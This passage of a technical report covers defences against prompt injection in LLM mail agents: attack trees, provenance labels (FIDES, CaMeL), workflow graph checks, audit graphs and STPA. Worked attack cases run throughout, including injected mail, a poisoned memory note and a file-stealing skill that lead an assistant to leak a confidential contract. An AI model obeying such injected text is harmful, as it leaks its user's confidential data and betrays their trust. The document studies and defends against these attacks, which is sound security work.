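A tree covers only the goals that someone thought of. The mail assistant's tree is about a stolen contract, so it leaves out a fraudster who wants the assistant to save false bank details. That attack could begin with the same kind of mail, but it would need its own tree. In his 1999 article on attack trees, Schneier concedes that an analyst may always forget an attack, and suggests passing the tree to other people, over several months if necessary. To find missing goals, the team could also go through the table of 16 source-effect pairs and ask who would benefit from each.

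The notation also has trouble with loops, such as the one formed when an agent's tool results return to its planner. Schneider's own map of the zones has arrows that lead back, but a tree runs only from the lowest steps up to the goal. Related notations often share this limit. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) surveys more than 30 methods built on directed acyclic graphs, which are networks of arrows without loops. Dehghantanha's causal threat graph, which traces attacker content to harm and marks the links a defence could cut, is also acyclic.

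An analyst can get around this by unrolling the loop, drawing each pass as a separate set of steps. Unrolling every possible run of the mail assistant would bring back the 3,125 five-step sequences, but the analyst only needs to keep the steps that matter to the attack, such as hostile text entering the context and a later command sending mail. A plain AND node doesn't record which step must come first, so the analyst has to write the order on the node.

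Memory needs the same treatment across sessions. For the archiving note, the tree would need separate nodes for saving the note on day 1 and retrieving it on day 8. The calculation would also change, because one saved note can enter the context repeatedly, so all 20 attempts could come from a single mail.

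## Labels that track where data came from

A team that assumes the model may follow any text it receives needs controls that work whatever the model requests. Blocking all outgoing mail is one such control, but an assistant that answers customers by email has to send some. With information-flow control, the harness allows or blocks each request based on where the data behind it came from. It labels each piece of data, works out labels for anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before running a tool.

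*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, dates the method back to 1976 and argues that unsafe behaviour can come from a text's influence as well as its content. The supplier's mail, for example, does no harm while it sits in the mailbox, and the contract leaves only because the mail influences a command to send.

### Two labels and a rule for combining them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is *trusted* or *untrusted*, depending on whether an attacker could have written or changed the data. The confidentiality label is *public* or *private*. *Untrusted* and *private* are the more restrictive values.

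Anything made from several inputs gets the more restrictive value of each label. With ⊔ for "combined with", a summary of a confidential contract and a web page gets

(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private).

The summary may repeat a lie from the web page, and it may reveal the contract.

Two levels of confidentiality are too coarse for mail, where different messages are private to different people. Costa and colleagues also allow the label to be a set of permitted readers, and combine two sets by keeping only the people in both. For example, if only the employee and the supplier may read the supplier's mail, and only the employee and the rival may read the rival's contract, then only the employee may read a text based on both.

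A label stays attached to data however the model rewords the text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which applies labels to privacy leaks, points out that a filter inspecting only the outgoing text can miss a paraphrase or a coded reference.

### A planning loop with a check in it

FIDES is the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft to test this idea. They treat the planner as a function that anyone can replace:

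(new state, action) = planner(state, latest message)

The action is one of three things: query the model, call a tool, or finish with an answer. A loop carries out the action and passes the result back to the planner as the next message. (Their "planner" is the code that decides what to send to the model and what to do with its output, so it belongs to the harness in this report's terms.)

Labels add four rules to the loop:

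1. The conversation has the combined label of all the messages in it.
2. The model's output has the label of the whole conversation, because nobody can tell reliably which parts influenced it.
3. Before each tool call, the loop compares the labels on the call and its inputs with a policy, and refuses the call if they don't comply.
4. A tool's result has the combined label of the call, its inputs and whatever data the tool read.

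Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if the call and its inputs are trusted. The second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. An injected instruction can still trigger a message under the second policy, but the policy limits what the message can reveal.

### The supplier's mail with labels on it

Suppose the mail assistant uses the first policy for sending mail, fetching pages and saving notes. Reading and searching are always allowed.

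| Step | Label of the context afterwards | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail | Trusted, public | No check |
| The model requests the mail | Trusted, public | Allowed |
| The mail tool returns the supplier's message | Untrusted, private | No check |
| The model requests a search for the rival's contract | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| The model requests a mail to the supplier with the contract attached | Untrusted, private | Blocked |
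| The model answers with a summary | Untrusted, private | Allowed |

The contract stays inside the company even though the model does everything the supplier asked. The harness blocks the command without detecting the attack, and would have blocked it even if the supplier's email had been harmless.

Of the 16 source-effect pairs, the policy removes six outright and three more for some notes.

| Source of the text | Reply to the user | Sent mail | Web request | Memory write |
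|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Mail | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Web page | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Memory entry | allowed | only from trusted notes | only from trusted notes | only from trusted notes |

The last row needs a record of where each note came from, such as the one MemLineage keeps. Retrieving the archiving note would then mark the context as untrusted, while sessions that retrieve only the employee's own notes would be unaffected.

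The analyst can examine 20 cases instead of the 3,125 five-step sequences, because there are five actions and a context can have only four combinations of the two labels. During a run, the context can only become more restricted.

Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, so these replies stay allowed. To stop a leak like EchoLeak, the harness would have to check the answer before displaying it, and their loop also permits this check.

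The drawback of this policy is that one mail restricts everything the assistant does after reading it. If the employee asks for a summary and wants it sent to a manager, the harness blocks the sending, because the model's context already contains untrusted mail. For the same reason, the assistant can't answer customers.

The second policy is less restrictive in some cases. If the context contains only one customer's mail, the assistant can reply to that customer, because the customer may read that mail. Once the assistant has read mail from two customers, only the employee may read the combination, so the harness blocks replies to either customer.

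### Keeping the mail in variables

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a way around this problem, also using a mail assistant as the example. One model plans and can call tools but never receives untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The harness stores the second model's output in a variable and gives the first model only the variable's name.

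FIDES does this selectively. It hides a tool result only if the result would make the context more restricted, so the planning model still receives everything else. The employee's request for a summary to a manager becomes three calls:

```text
read_mail(today)                        -> #mail
query_llm("Summarise these", #mail)     -> #summary
send_mail(to=manager, body=#summary)
```

The planning model requests the last call without having received any mail, so the call is trusted. The recipient is also trusted because it came from the employee's request. Only the body is untrusted, and the policy can allow that. A plain DFD has no mark to show that the mail supplies text for the message but doesn't determine who receives it. An injected instruction could still make the summary false or empty.

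Sometimes the plan depends on the content of a mail, as when the employee asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if a mail requests one. FIDES lets the planning model read a variable, but this makes the context untrusted. Alternatively, the harness can force the quarantined model to answer only yes or no. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer where it would block free text, because one bit can't carry an instruction to send a contract. An attacker could still change the answer and make the assistant add a false meeting.

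*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) loosens the pattern in another way, by letting a secondary agent that handles outside data use tools until it reads something untrusted. The labels restrict the agent only after that.

### CaMeL: a program written before the mail arrives

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, settles the plan earlier. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which a special interpreter runs. The model writes the program from the request alone. The program for the morning's summary would contain no command to send mail, and the supplier's text could not add one.

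Fixing the program doesn't protect the data that passes through it. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the price list to whoever requested it in the latest mail:

```python
mail = get_latest_mail()
address = query_quarantined_llm("Who wants the price list?", mail)
send_mail(to=address, attachment=price_list)
```

The steps are right, but an attacker who controls the mail can supply any address. Willison acknowledges that his original pattern had this flaw. CaMeL fixes this by tagging every variable with its sources and permitted readers. Because the address comes from the mail, the interpreter sends the price list only if a policy already allows that address or the employee approves it.

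FIDES can express the same rule. In their benchmark tests, however, Costa and colleagues checked the label on the call but not the integrity labels on its inputs, so an email could have supplied a recipient through a variable. A company that copied the test policy would have the same gap.

CaMeL is also less flexible than FIDES because its model can't revise the plan after seeing a tool's result. FIDES allows this, but the context then becomes untrusted. A CaMeL program can contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which one runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering and extends the system to several agents. A hostile message can then determine which of the calls already in the combined plan run, but it can't add a call. This is still dangerous if one branch sends a contract.

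Because the program exists before anything runs, a team can check it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to examine every path through them. One rule forbids direct messages to untrusted recipients. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the language model tries to repair the program. The translation over-approximates loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program.

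### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They paired each user task with every attack goal in its setting and used an attack that names the agent's tools. The completion rates in the table are simple averages over the four settings, measured without attacks. GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models from 2024.

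| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 84% | 84% |
| Basic agent, labels checked | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, labels checked | 0 | 50% | 61% |

The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored, such as a call that AgentDojo counted even though the policy had stopped it.

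The zeros depend on labels chosen with knowledge of the attacks. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't do this because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. The results show that the checks work when the labels are right, but they don't measure how often a team would label data correctly.

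The failed tasks are more informative about everyday use. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures happened because the model confused variable names or opened a variable unnecessarily, and the stronger model made fewer of these mistakes.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers found two successful injections when they evaluated it on AgentDojo. One was a payment that the user had asked the agent to make by following a document's instructions. The other was a hotel review that the agent had only quoted. Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. With its policies off, it completed 67% of the runs with one model and 71% with the other. With them on, it completed 37.5% with each model and stopped every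 attack in the runs that finished.

In their breakdown of the attacks, 97 of the 144 pairs of banking task and attack needed a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would never include. The fixed program alone could stop those, so labels mattered mainly for the other 47.

Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 65% to 75% of the same tasks. Before it reads any outside data, it can mark certain uses of untrusted data as acceptable, a step called *endorsement*. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment based on a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, the agent blocked that attack but completed fewer tasks.

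The loss in completed tasks depends heavily on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran AgentDojo with the FIDES policy in a different enforcement system. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, but when there were no attacks the agent completed only 33% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent that relied on its built-in defence. With a policy based on the origin of particular data, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

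Isolation without labels reduces task completion even less. AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, gives each tool call to a separate worker that can return only data in a fixed format. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent, and attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time. That rate was measured against particular attacks, and a new attack could succeed more often.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up to FIDES, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to the usual way of measuring how much protection reduces an agent's usefulness. Earlier studies stopped a protected agent whenever it broke a policy, but let an unprotected one act freely. In practice, a careful company would make someone approve the unprotected agent's actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore compared how many tasks each agent, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, could finish without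 any approval.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 24% |
| Basic agent, approval only when labels break the policy | 36% |
| FIDES | 50% |
| Prudentia, the new agent | 59% |

Prudentia gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a text once instead of approving each action that follows. If an email contains ten tasks, the user makes one decision instead of ten, but an email endorsed by mistake can then direct trusted actions.

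This comparison answers the objection that labels make agents useless. A company that would otherwise ask an employee to approve every outgoing email gets more done with labels, although a completely unsupervised agent would finish more tasks. However, Kolluri and colleagues simulated the approvals and assumed that people would reject every injected action, which tired employees may not do.

### What the labels guarantee

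The strict policy guarantees that the mail assistant's harness will not send mail, fetch a page or save a note if the context that produced the request contained untrusted text. This guarantee holds whatever the model outputs, but it rests on three assumptions.

Label tracking assumes that every label is correct. If the harness marks a shared folder as trusted and a supplier can write to it, the supplier's text is treated as the company's own. So is a hostile email that the employee pastes into a request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of CaMeL's three main gaps. FIDES likewise assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

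*Every request and every result passes through the harness.* A tool that could send mail by another route would bypass the check. The label also has to stay attached to the data through every step in between. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL's interpreter inserted an untrusted value into fixed text, it labelled the result as trusted.

*The policy covers the right actions.* If a policy covers outgoing mail but classes web requests as harmless, stolen data can still leave through the web tool, inside the URL of a request.

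Secrets are harder to protect than actions. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent forbidden direct flows, such as copying part of a contract into an email. They don't claim that it stops someone from learning a fact by watching which tools the agent calls. For example, if the assistant emails a customer only when a contract is worth more than a million, sending the email reveals something about the contract's value, even if the text contains nothing from the contract.

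CaMeL tracks some of these indirect flows but misses others. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets a variable to true, then changes it to false in a branch that it skips if a secret account balance is high. CaMeL's interpreter updates labels only on branches that run, so when the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues' own system comes with a machine-checked proof that rules out this class of leak.

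These labels don't help if a trusted instruction is wrong or the model misreads it. If an employee types the wrong address, or the model misreads a harmless request, the assistant can send the contract to a stranger even though every label is correct. Telling the assistant to do whatever a document says is a similar mistake, because it lets anyone who can edit the document decide what the assistant does.

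### Writing the labels on a data flow diagram

To label an ordinary DFD, a team first writes a starting label on each arrow that brings in data. It then combines the labels of arrows that meet in a process and writes the result on the arrows that leave that process. Finally, it writes the label that the policy requires next to each arrow that can cause an effect. The table shows these labels for the original mail assistant, which uses a single model.

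| Arrow | Label it can carry | Label the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| User to harness | Trusted, private | None |
| Correspondent to mail tool | Untrusted, private | None |
| Website to web tool | Untrusted, public | None |
| Harness to model | Untrusted, private | None |
| Model to harness | Untrusted, private | None |
| Harness to mail tool, when sending | Untrusted, private | Trusted command and recipient |
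| Harness to web tool | Untrusted, private | Trusted address, public data |
| Harness to persistent memory | Untrusted, private | Trusted note |

The last three rows are the findings, because the arrow in each can carry data that its policy forbids. For each of these arrows, the team has to add a check or name the person or program allowed to change the label. If a label changes from untrusted to trusted without explanation, the diagram has an error.

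The labels in the diagram describe the worst case over all runs, so a harness that enforced them as written would never send an email. The harness has to track the actual labels during each run, and the diagram shows where.

To show a quarantined model, the team draws a second circle and two more arrows, which adds 12 STRIDE questions to the original 84. The team can now label the arrow to the planning model "trusted" and the arrow to the quarantined model "untrusted". A reader can see from these labels that moving an email from the quarantined model to the planning model would undo the protection.

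Adding the data's type to each label, as FIDES does, also distinguishes the mail assistant from the fixed-rule mail sorter, which plain STRIDE could not do. The arrow leaving the hosted model would be labelled "untrusted, any text", while the one leaving the sorter would be labelled "untrusted, one of ten folder names", and no folder name can make the harness send a contract.

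## Graphs extracted from code and execution records

If a developer gives the mail assistant a calendar tool and nobody adds it to the diagram, the team won't label the connections to it. A pytm program can have the same gap, because an analyst writes it by hand. Several groups therefore derive the model from the system's source code or from a record of what the system did.

### Reading a workflow from source code

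Many developers build agents with a framework such as LangGraph, in which their code names the steps of a workflow and connects them. An ordinary code scanner sees only a series of function calls, not the graph they build. APSIS, a tool that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, recovers the graph without running the workflow. It represents each workflow as

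W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ)

V is the set of steps, and E is the set of connections between them. Σ is the shared state, which steps read and write through named slots called channels. κ gives each step a kind, such as agent, tool, human approval or router (a step that selects the next branch). λ adds facts about behaviour, such as whether an input is mandatory.

A graph that shows only the connections between steps would miss many faults. Suppose two branches of a mail workflow run in parallel and write their summaries to the same channel. Every connection is correct, but if the channel keeps only the last write, one summary is lost. Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how the steps fit together. About three quarters of these bugs were not visible in the connections.

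APSIS has 12 checks in six categories. To test them, the researchers took 135 reported bugs from six frameworks and paired each faulty workflow with its repaired version. A warning about a repaired version counted as a false alarm.

| Category | What APSIS looks for | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step that can never start, or a loop with no exit | 81% | 5% |
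| Broken data handoffs | A step that sends data its successor can't accept | 84% | 0% |
| Misrouted dispatch | A route to a step that doesn't exist | 88% | 20% |
| Corrupted shared state | Parallel writes that overwrite each other | 81% | 6% |
| Unwired subflows | A nested workflow that never receives its input | 85% | 8% |
| Role and interrupt violations | A coordinator with tools of its own, or approvals in the wrong order | 89% | 11% |

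Overall, APSIS found 84% of the bugs and raised false alarms on 8% of the repaired versions, and 91% of its warnings were correct. With only the checks on connections, it found 50%. The frameworks' own validators found none. Three language models found 77% to 88% but flagged about half to two thirds of the repaired versions.

The test favours APSIS in two ways. First, Chen and colleagues kept only bugs that leave a trace in the graph, so the 84% detection rate excludes bugs the method could never find. Second, half of the test workflows were faulty. If only one in ten were, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce 84 correct warnings and 72 false ones for every 1,000 workflows, so only about 54% of the warnings would be correct.

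Results on live projects are more persuasive. APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories, and the maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. In one project, concurrent users shared a single in-memory store, and an approval could resume the wrong run. A hand-drawn DFD of that project could have shown one data store and one approval step and looked sound.

These checks don't look for prompt injection, and a correctly wired workflow could still send the supplier its rival's contract. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), an earlier tool that reads workflows from four frameworks, has a more useful check for that case. It deletes every human approval step from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool can still be reached from the start. If it can, some path to that tool avoids approval.

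Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows as a benchmark, and 55% of them broke a rule requiring human approval. They don't offer this figure as an estimate for real systems. With LangGraph, their tool identifies a human reviewer partly by the step's name, so a step called "human review" that approves everything automatically might pass.

Other checks depend on what the model does inside a step. *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies that each step's requirements follow from the results of earlier steps, but it assumes that a model step produces its stated result, which an injected instruction can prevent.

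### When the agent chooses its own steps

Chen and colleagues contrast fixed workflows with an agent that organises its work through free-form prompting, which may loop, skip a step or act before checking a condition. The mail assistant is this second kind of agent, and its source code yields a small graph in which the model leads to any tool and every tool leads back to the model. All 3,125 possible five-step sequences fit that graph, so checking the order of steps against it would detect little.

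The code still shows which tools exist and where the harness checks a request. If the harness requires approval before every outgoing email, the test that deletes approval steps works even on this loop, because no other route leads to sending an email.

*AgentFlow* (2026) extracts a graph of agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies, with edges for dependencies, data flow and control flow. Its evaluation reports 238 risks in real programs where text from a prompt could reach a tool. Such a path is worth investigating, but the graph alone doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

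*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) distinguishes tool code that passes on the agent's input from tool code that overwrites it with a constant. If the mail tool replaced every requested recipient with the employee's manager, the supplier's text could no longer determine who received the mail. A scanner that only looked for a send command would treat this tool the same as one that used the requested recipient.

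Extraction can also keep a threat model up to date. TITO, the scanner described earlier, compares the threats in a proposed code change with those in the current version and reports only the differences. A developer who adds the calendar tool would see the new threats before the change takes effect. In a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, TITO's developers report that it scanned a sample agent in about three seconds and found 24 assets and 169 data flows. They don't report how many of those flows an independent reviewer confirmed. A graph of that size is hard to review by eye, so a team may still want a smaller drawing for discussion.

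### Joining capabilities to what happened

Source code can't show which permitted actions the assistant took on a particular morning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, combine an inventory of the agent's parts with a record of its runs. They call the result Agent-BOM, after the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Formally, it is

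B = (A, V, E, α)

where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the directed edges and α the security attributes attached to them.

The nodes form two layers. The static layer holds what the agent can use, and the runtime layer holds what happened in a run.

| Layer | Node types |
|---|---|
| Static capabilities | Agent, code, language model, prompt, tool, skill, long-term memory |
| Runtime states | External input, goal, context, reasoning, decision, action, observation |

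Identities, roles and policy boundaries can be separate nodes or attributes. The edges fall into four families.

| Edge family | Edge types | Example from the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Structural dependency | `has_prompt`, `uses_model`, `loads_tool`, `loads_skill`, `depends_on` | The assistant loads the mail tool |
| Runtime evolution | `flows_to`, `transitions_to`, `influences`, `acts_on`, `emits` | A mail flows to the context |
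| Cross-layer binding | `reads_from`, `selects`, `invokes`, `writes_to`, `updates` | An action invokes the mail tool |
| Cross-agent propagation | `sends_to`, `delegates_to`, `responds_to`, `shares_context_with`, `shares_memory_with` | None, because there is only one agent |

Attributes record details such as a text's source and trust level, where a tool's inputs came from, and whether the user confirmed an action. The archiving note's path could look like this:

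| Day | Node | What it records | Edge from this node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | External input | The correspondent's mail, marked as untrusted | `flows_to` the context |
| 1 | Goal | Summarise the morning's mail | `influences` the decision |
| 1 | Context | The employee's request and the mail | `influences` the decision |
| 1 | Decision | Save the archiving preference | `transitions_to` the action |
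| 1 | Action | Save the note | `writes_to` long-term memory |
| 8 | Goal | Send the contract to the customer | `influences` the decision |
| 8 | Context | The employee's request and the saved note | `reads_from` long-term memory |
| 8 | Decision | Send the contract with a copy to the outside address | `selects` the mail tool |
| 8 | Action | Send the mail | `invokes` the mail tool |
| 8 | Observation | The mail tool reports two recipients | None |

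The memory belongs to the static layer, so both days connect to the same node. An investigator can start with the unexpected recipient and work back to the mail that introduced the address.

Each audit rule has four parts: a starting node or edge, a search backwards for the source, a search forwards for the effects, and the conditions for reporting a problem. The rule for memory poisoning starts at the write to memory. It reports a problem if the text came from an untrusted source and later influenced the agent's reasoning or actions.

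Li and colleagues built a plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and ran it with GPT-5. They staged four attacks that together covered all ten risks in OWASP's agentic Top 10. In the attack most like the archiving note, the agent saved a command disguised as a maintenance rule and used it in a later session to delete its own workspace. Another attack used a weather skill that secretly read local files and sent them out. The other two involved a tampered message between agents and one agent causing another to send mail without confirmation.

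The graph connected cause and effect in all four cases. But Li and colleagues staged the attacks themselves and report no rates of missed attacks or false alarms. They also didn't test whether investigators work faster or more accurately with the graph than with ordinary logs. Some rules depend on judgements, such as whether a goal has deviated from the user's request, that can be as hard as spotting the injected instruction.

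### Describing the context piece by piece

The DFD shows the whole context as one arrow from the harness to the model. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) introduces the Agentic Context Description Language (ACDL), which an analyst can use to describe what that arrow carries at each step. ACDL specifies which pieces of text enter the context, in what order and under what conditions, but leaves out their exact wording.

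A reusable fragment for the mail assistant might look like this (a complete specification would also assign each piece to a message role, such as system or user):

```text
StrFrag MailContext[@T]: {
  INSTRUCTIONS
  retrieveNotes(sys.memory[@T], env.user_input[@1])
  env.user_input[@1]
  ForEach(@t: range(1, @T)) {
    resp.tool_request[@t]
    sys.tool_result[@t]
  }
}
```

`@T` is the current step, and capital letters mark fixed text. The prefix `env` marks information from the environment, `sys` marks state the system keeps, and `resp` marks the model's earlier output. At step 1 the context contains the instructions, any retrieved notes and the employee's request. At step 4 it also contains three tool requests and their results.

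The loop shows that an email stays in the context after the assistant has read it. If the harness kept only the latest result, the specification would have no loop over earlier results, but the DFD would look the same. The retrieval line shows that saved notes enter the context before the model has made any decision.

Peleg Pelc and colleagues separate `env` from `sys` partly because the difference matters for trust. But the prefixes don't identify who wrote a text. Many of their examples put tool results under `sys`, and in the fragment above, the supplier's mail and the archiving note would both have that prefix. An analyst still needs integrity labels, or more specific names such as `env.mail_text`.

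A specification of OpenClaw's main loop, based on its code and recorded model calls, shows that the harness sometimes places pending messages in the same user message as the user's own request. An analyst would want to know who can write those messages and whether the model can tell them apart from the request.

Most of the evidence for ACDL consists of worked descriptions like this one. In a small experiment, Peleg Pelc and colleagues arranged the same agent's context in seven ways and ran it on GPT-4 Turbo. Success on reasoning tasks ranged from 73% to 78%, but the arrangement made little difference to stronger models on the same benchmark. The experiment measured how well the agent works, not whether ACDL helps analysts find threats. ACDL also cannot cleanly describe agents that run on separate clocks and change the same memory. Because people normally write the specification by hand,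 it can become outdated, just as a DFD can.

### Comparing the design with a run

A design diagram shows what the mail assistant may do, including things it never does. A run graph shows what it did. To compare them, the team has to use the same names and level of detail in both, for example by grouping the individual tool calls in the run under the arrows of the DFD. If D is the set of flows on the design diagram and R the set in the run, the differences are

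R − D = flows that occurred but are not on the diagram

D − R = flows on the diagram that did not occur

| Difference | Example | What the team should consider |
|---|---|---|
| R − D | The assistant reads a calendar through a tool added last month | Adding the missing flow to the diagram and analysing it |
| R − D | The web tool fetches a page from the payroll server | Adding the missing restriction to the tool or network |
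| D − R | The assistant has not saved a note in three months | Removing its right to write to memory |

The comparison doesn't show whether the diagram or the system is wrong. The calendar and payroll cases look alike in the graphs, and only the team knows which one it wanted.

Comparing arrows would miss the supplier's trick. If the harness retrieves no notes, the run uses nine data flows, all of them among the 16 on the diagram, so R − D is empty. The nine flows carry the employee's request, the context, the model's output, the commands to the mail tool and their results, the mailbox traffic in both directions, the outgoing mail and the final summary.

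The difference appears once the team adds the delegation for the task, which lets the assistant search and read only mail received today while it summarises the morning's mail. The run graph shows a search for an older contract and a command to send it, both outside the delegation. The harness should have refused both actions, so the team has found a missing restriction.

Agentproof turns a rule about the order of events, such as the one requiring approval between reading an email and sending one, into a small state machine. The same state machine can check every path through a workflow graph before deployment and the actual events afterwards. Before deployment, the tool pairs each step in the graph with each state of the machine, so it can check a loop without listing every possible sequence of steps.

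### What a record can miss

A graph built from execution records shows only the flows that occurred in recorded runs. Suppose a dangerous flow occurs in one run in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that 300 recorded runs all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. An attacker can also try to trigger an unrecorded flow by waiting for an unusual task or writing an email unlike any the assistant has read before. A missing arrow in a run graph is therefore much weaker evidence that a flow cannot happen than a missing arrow in a design diagram where a network rule blocks the flow.

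Logs can also omit part of a run. In a leak like EchoLeak, the employee's screen requests an outside image after the harness has delivered the answer. A harness log would end with the answer, so the graph would omit the leak unless the team also collected records from the employee's computer or the network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that coarse logs produce incomplete graphs. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the records, which would be unsafe if the assistant's tools could edit the log files.

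The edges from reasoning to decisions need particular caution. The harness can record with certainty that the supplier's mail was in the context and that the model then requested the contract, but not why the model requested it. If the model writes that the employee would want the supplier to have the contract, that explanation is more text from the same model and may leave out the real cause.

An investigator can test the connection by repeating the model call with and without the mail, while the harness blocks any resulting tool requests. Each version needs several runs because the output can vary. If 18 of 20 calls with the mail produced a request for the contract, and none of 20 calls without it did, that would be good evidence that the mail caused the request, regardless of any explanation in the model's output.

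## Control-structure diagrams from safety engineering

Repeating a model call can show why the model requested a harmful mail, but only after it has made the request. Before deployment, a team can start from an action, such as sending mail, and work out when it would cause harm. Safety engineers do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT used mainly in high-risk fields such as aviation.

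STPA assumes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car ferry service in Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and the cars could not leave the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

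### Controllers, feedback and beliefs

An STPA diagram is called a control structure. It shows a *controller* that issues *control actions* to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* from it. The controller uses a *control algorithm* to choose its actions, based on a *process model*, which is its set of beliefs about the process and its surroundings. "Belief" is a technical term here that applies to software as well as people.

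*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the loop with a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer received a signal that the craft had touched down. The computer's process model was wrong, so the computer switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air.

Height on the diagram shows authority, so control actions point down and feedback points up. Triggering a response doesn't count as control. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic controllers respond, for example, but has no authority over them. Similarly, the mail assistant may answer an outside correspondent's email but shouldn't take orders from its sender. Prompt injection is feedback that the planner treats as a command from above.

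The method suits a planner because the analyst can ask when an action would be unsafe without knowing how the controller chooses it. Leveson and Thomas point out that control structures often include people, for whom nobody has an executable model. The diagram also does not assume that anyone obeys a command. MIT's list of STPA publications includes a 2023 analysis of an aircraft controlled by a neural network, whose algorithm is also hard to read.

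### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The analyst first lists the losses that the company wants to prevent. Two are enough for the mail assistant:

- L1: An outsider learns confidential information.
- L2: The company loses a customer's business.

A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances:

- H1: Confidential information is in a mail to someone with no right to it (L1).
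- H2: A customer has missing, late or wrong information from the company (L2).

H1 could occur without L1, because the supplier might never open the mail containing its rival's contract. The distinction is useful because the company can control what the assistant sends but not what the supplier reads. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, which for H1 is that a mail may contain confidential information only if every recipient has a right to it.

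The second step is to draw the control structure. For the mail assistant, it has three controllers.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Beliefs that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Give a task, approve a mail | Answers, requests for approval | What the assistant has sent, and to whom |
| Planner | Read mail, send mail, fetch a page, read memory, write memory, answer | Tool results, saved notes | What the employee wants, and who may receive what |
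| Harness | Carry out a request | The planner's requests, the record of the run | Whether the employee has authorised the action |

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure alone can reveal a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. The employee is such a controller, because they learn what the assistant has sent from an answer that the planner writes. If that answer leaves out the mail to the supplier, the employee will believe that nothing left the company. The harness could fix this by sending the employee its own list of outgoing mail, which the planner can't edit. The DFD would look the same before and after this fix, with one arrow from the harness to the user labelled "answers".

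### Four ways that sending mail can be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst checks each control action against four types of unsafe action. The table applies them to the planner's "send mail" action.

| Type | Unsafe circumstances | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent when needed | A customer needs a delivery date by noon, and the assistant writes a reply but never sends it | H2 |
| Sent when harmful | The mail contains a contract, and the employee has not authorised the recipient | H1 |
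| Sent at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant quotes a price before it reads the mail that corrects the price list | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Automatic holiday replies continue after the employee has returned | H2 |

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration, such as automatic replies, which continue until someone or something stops them. For sending a single mail, the analyst would normally enter "not applicable" and explain why.

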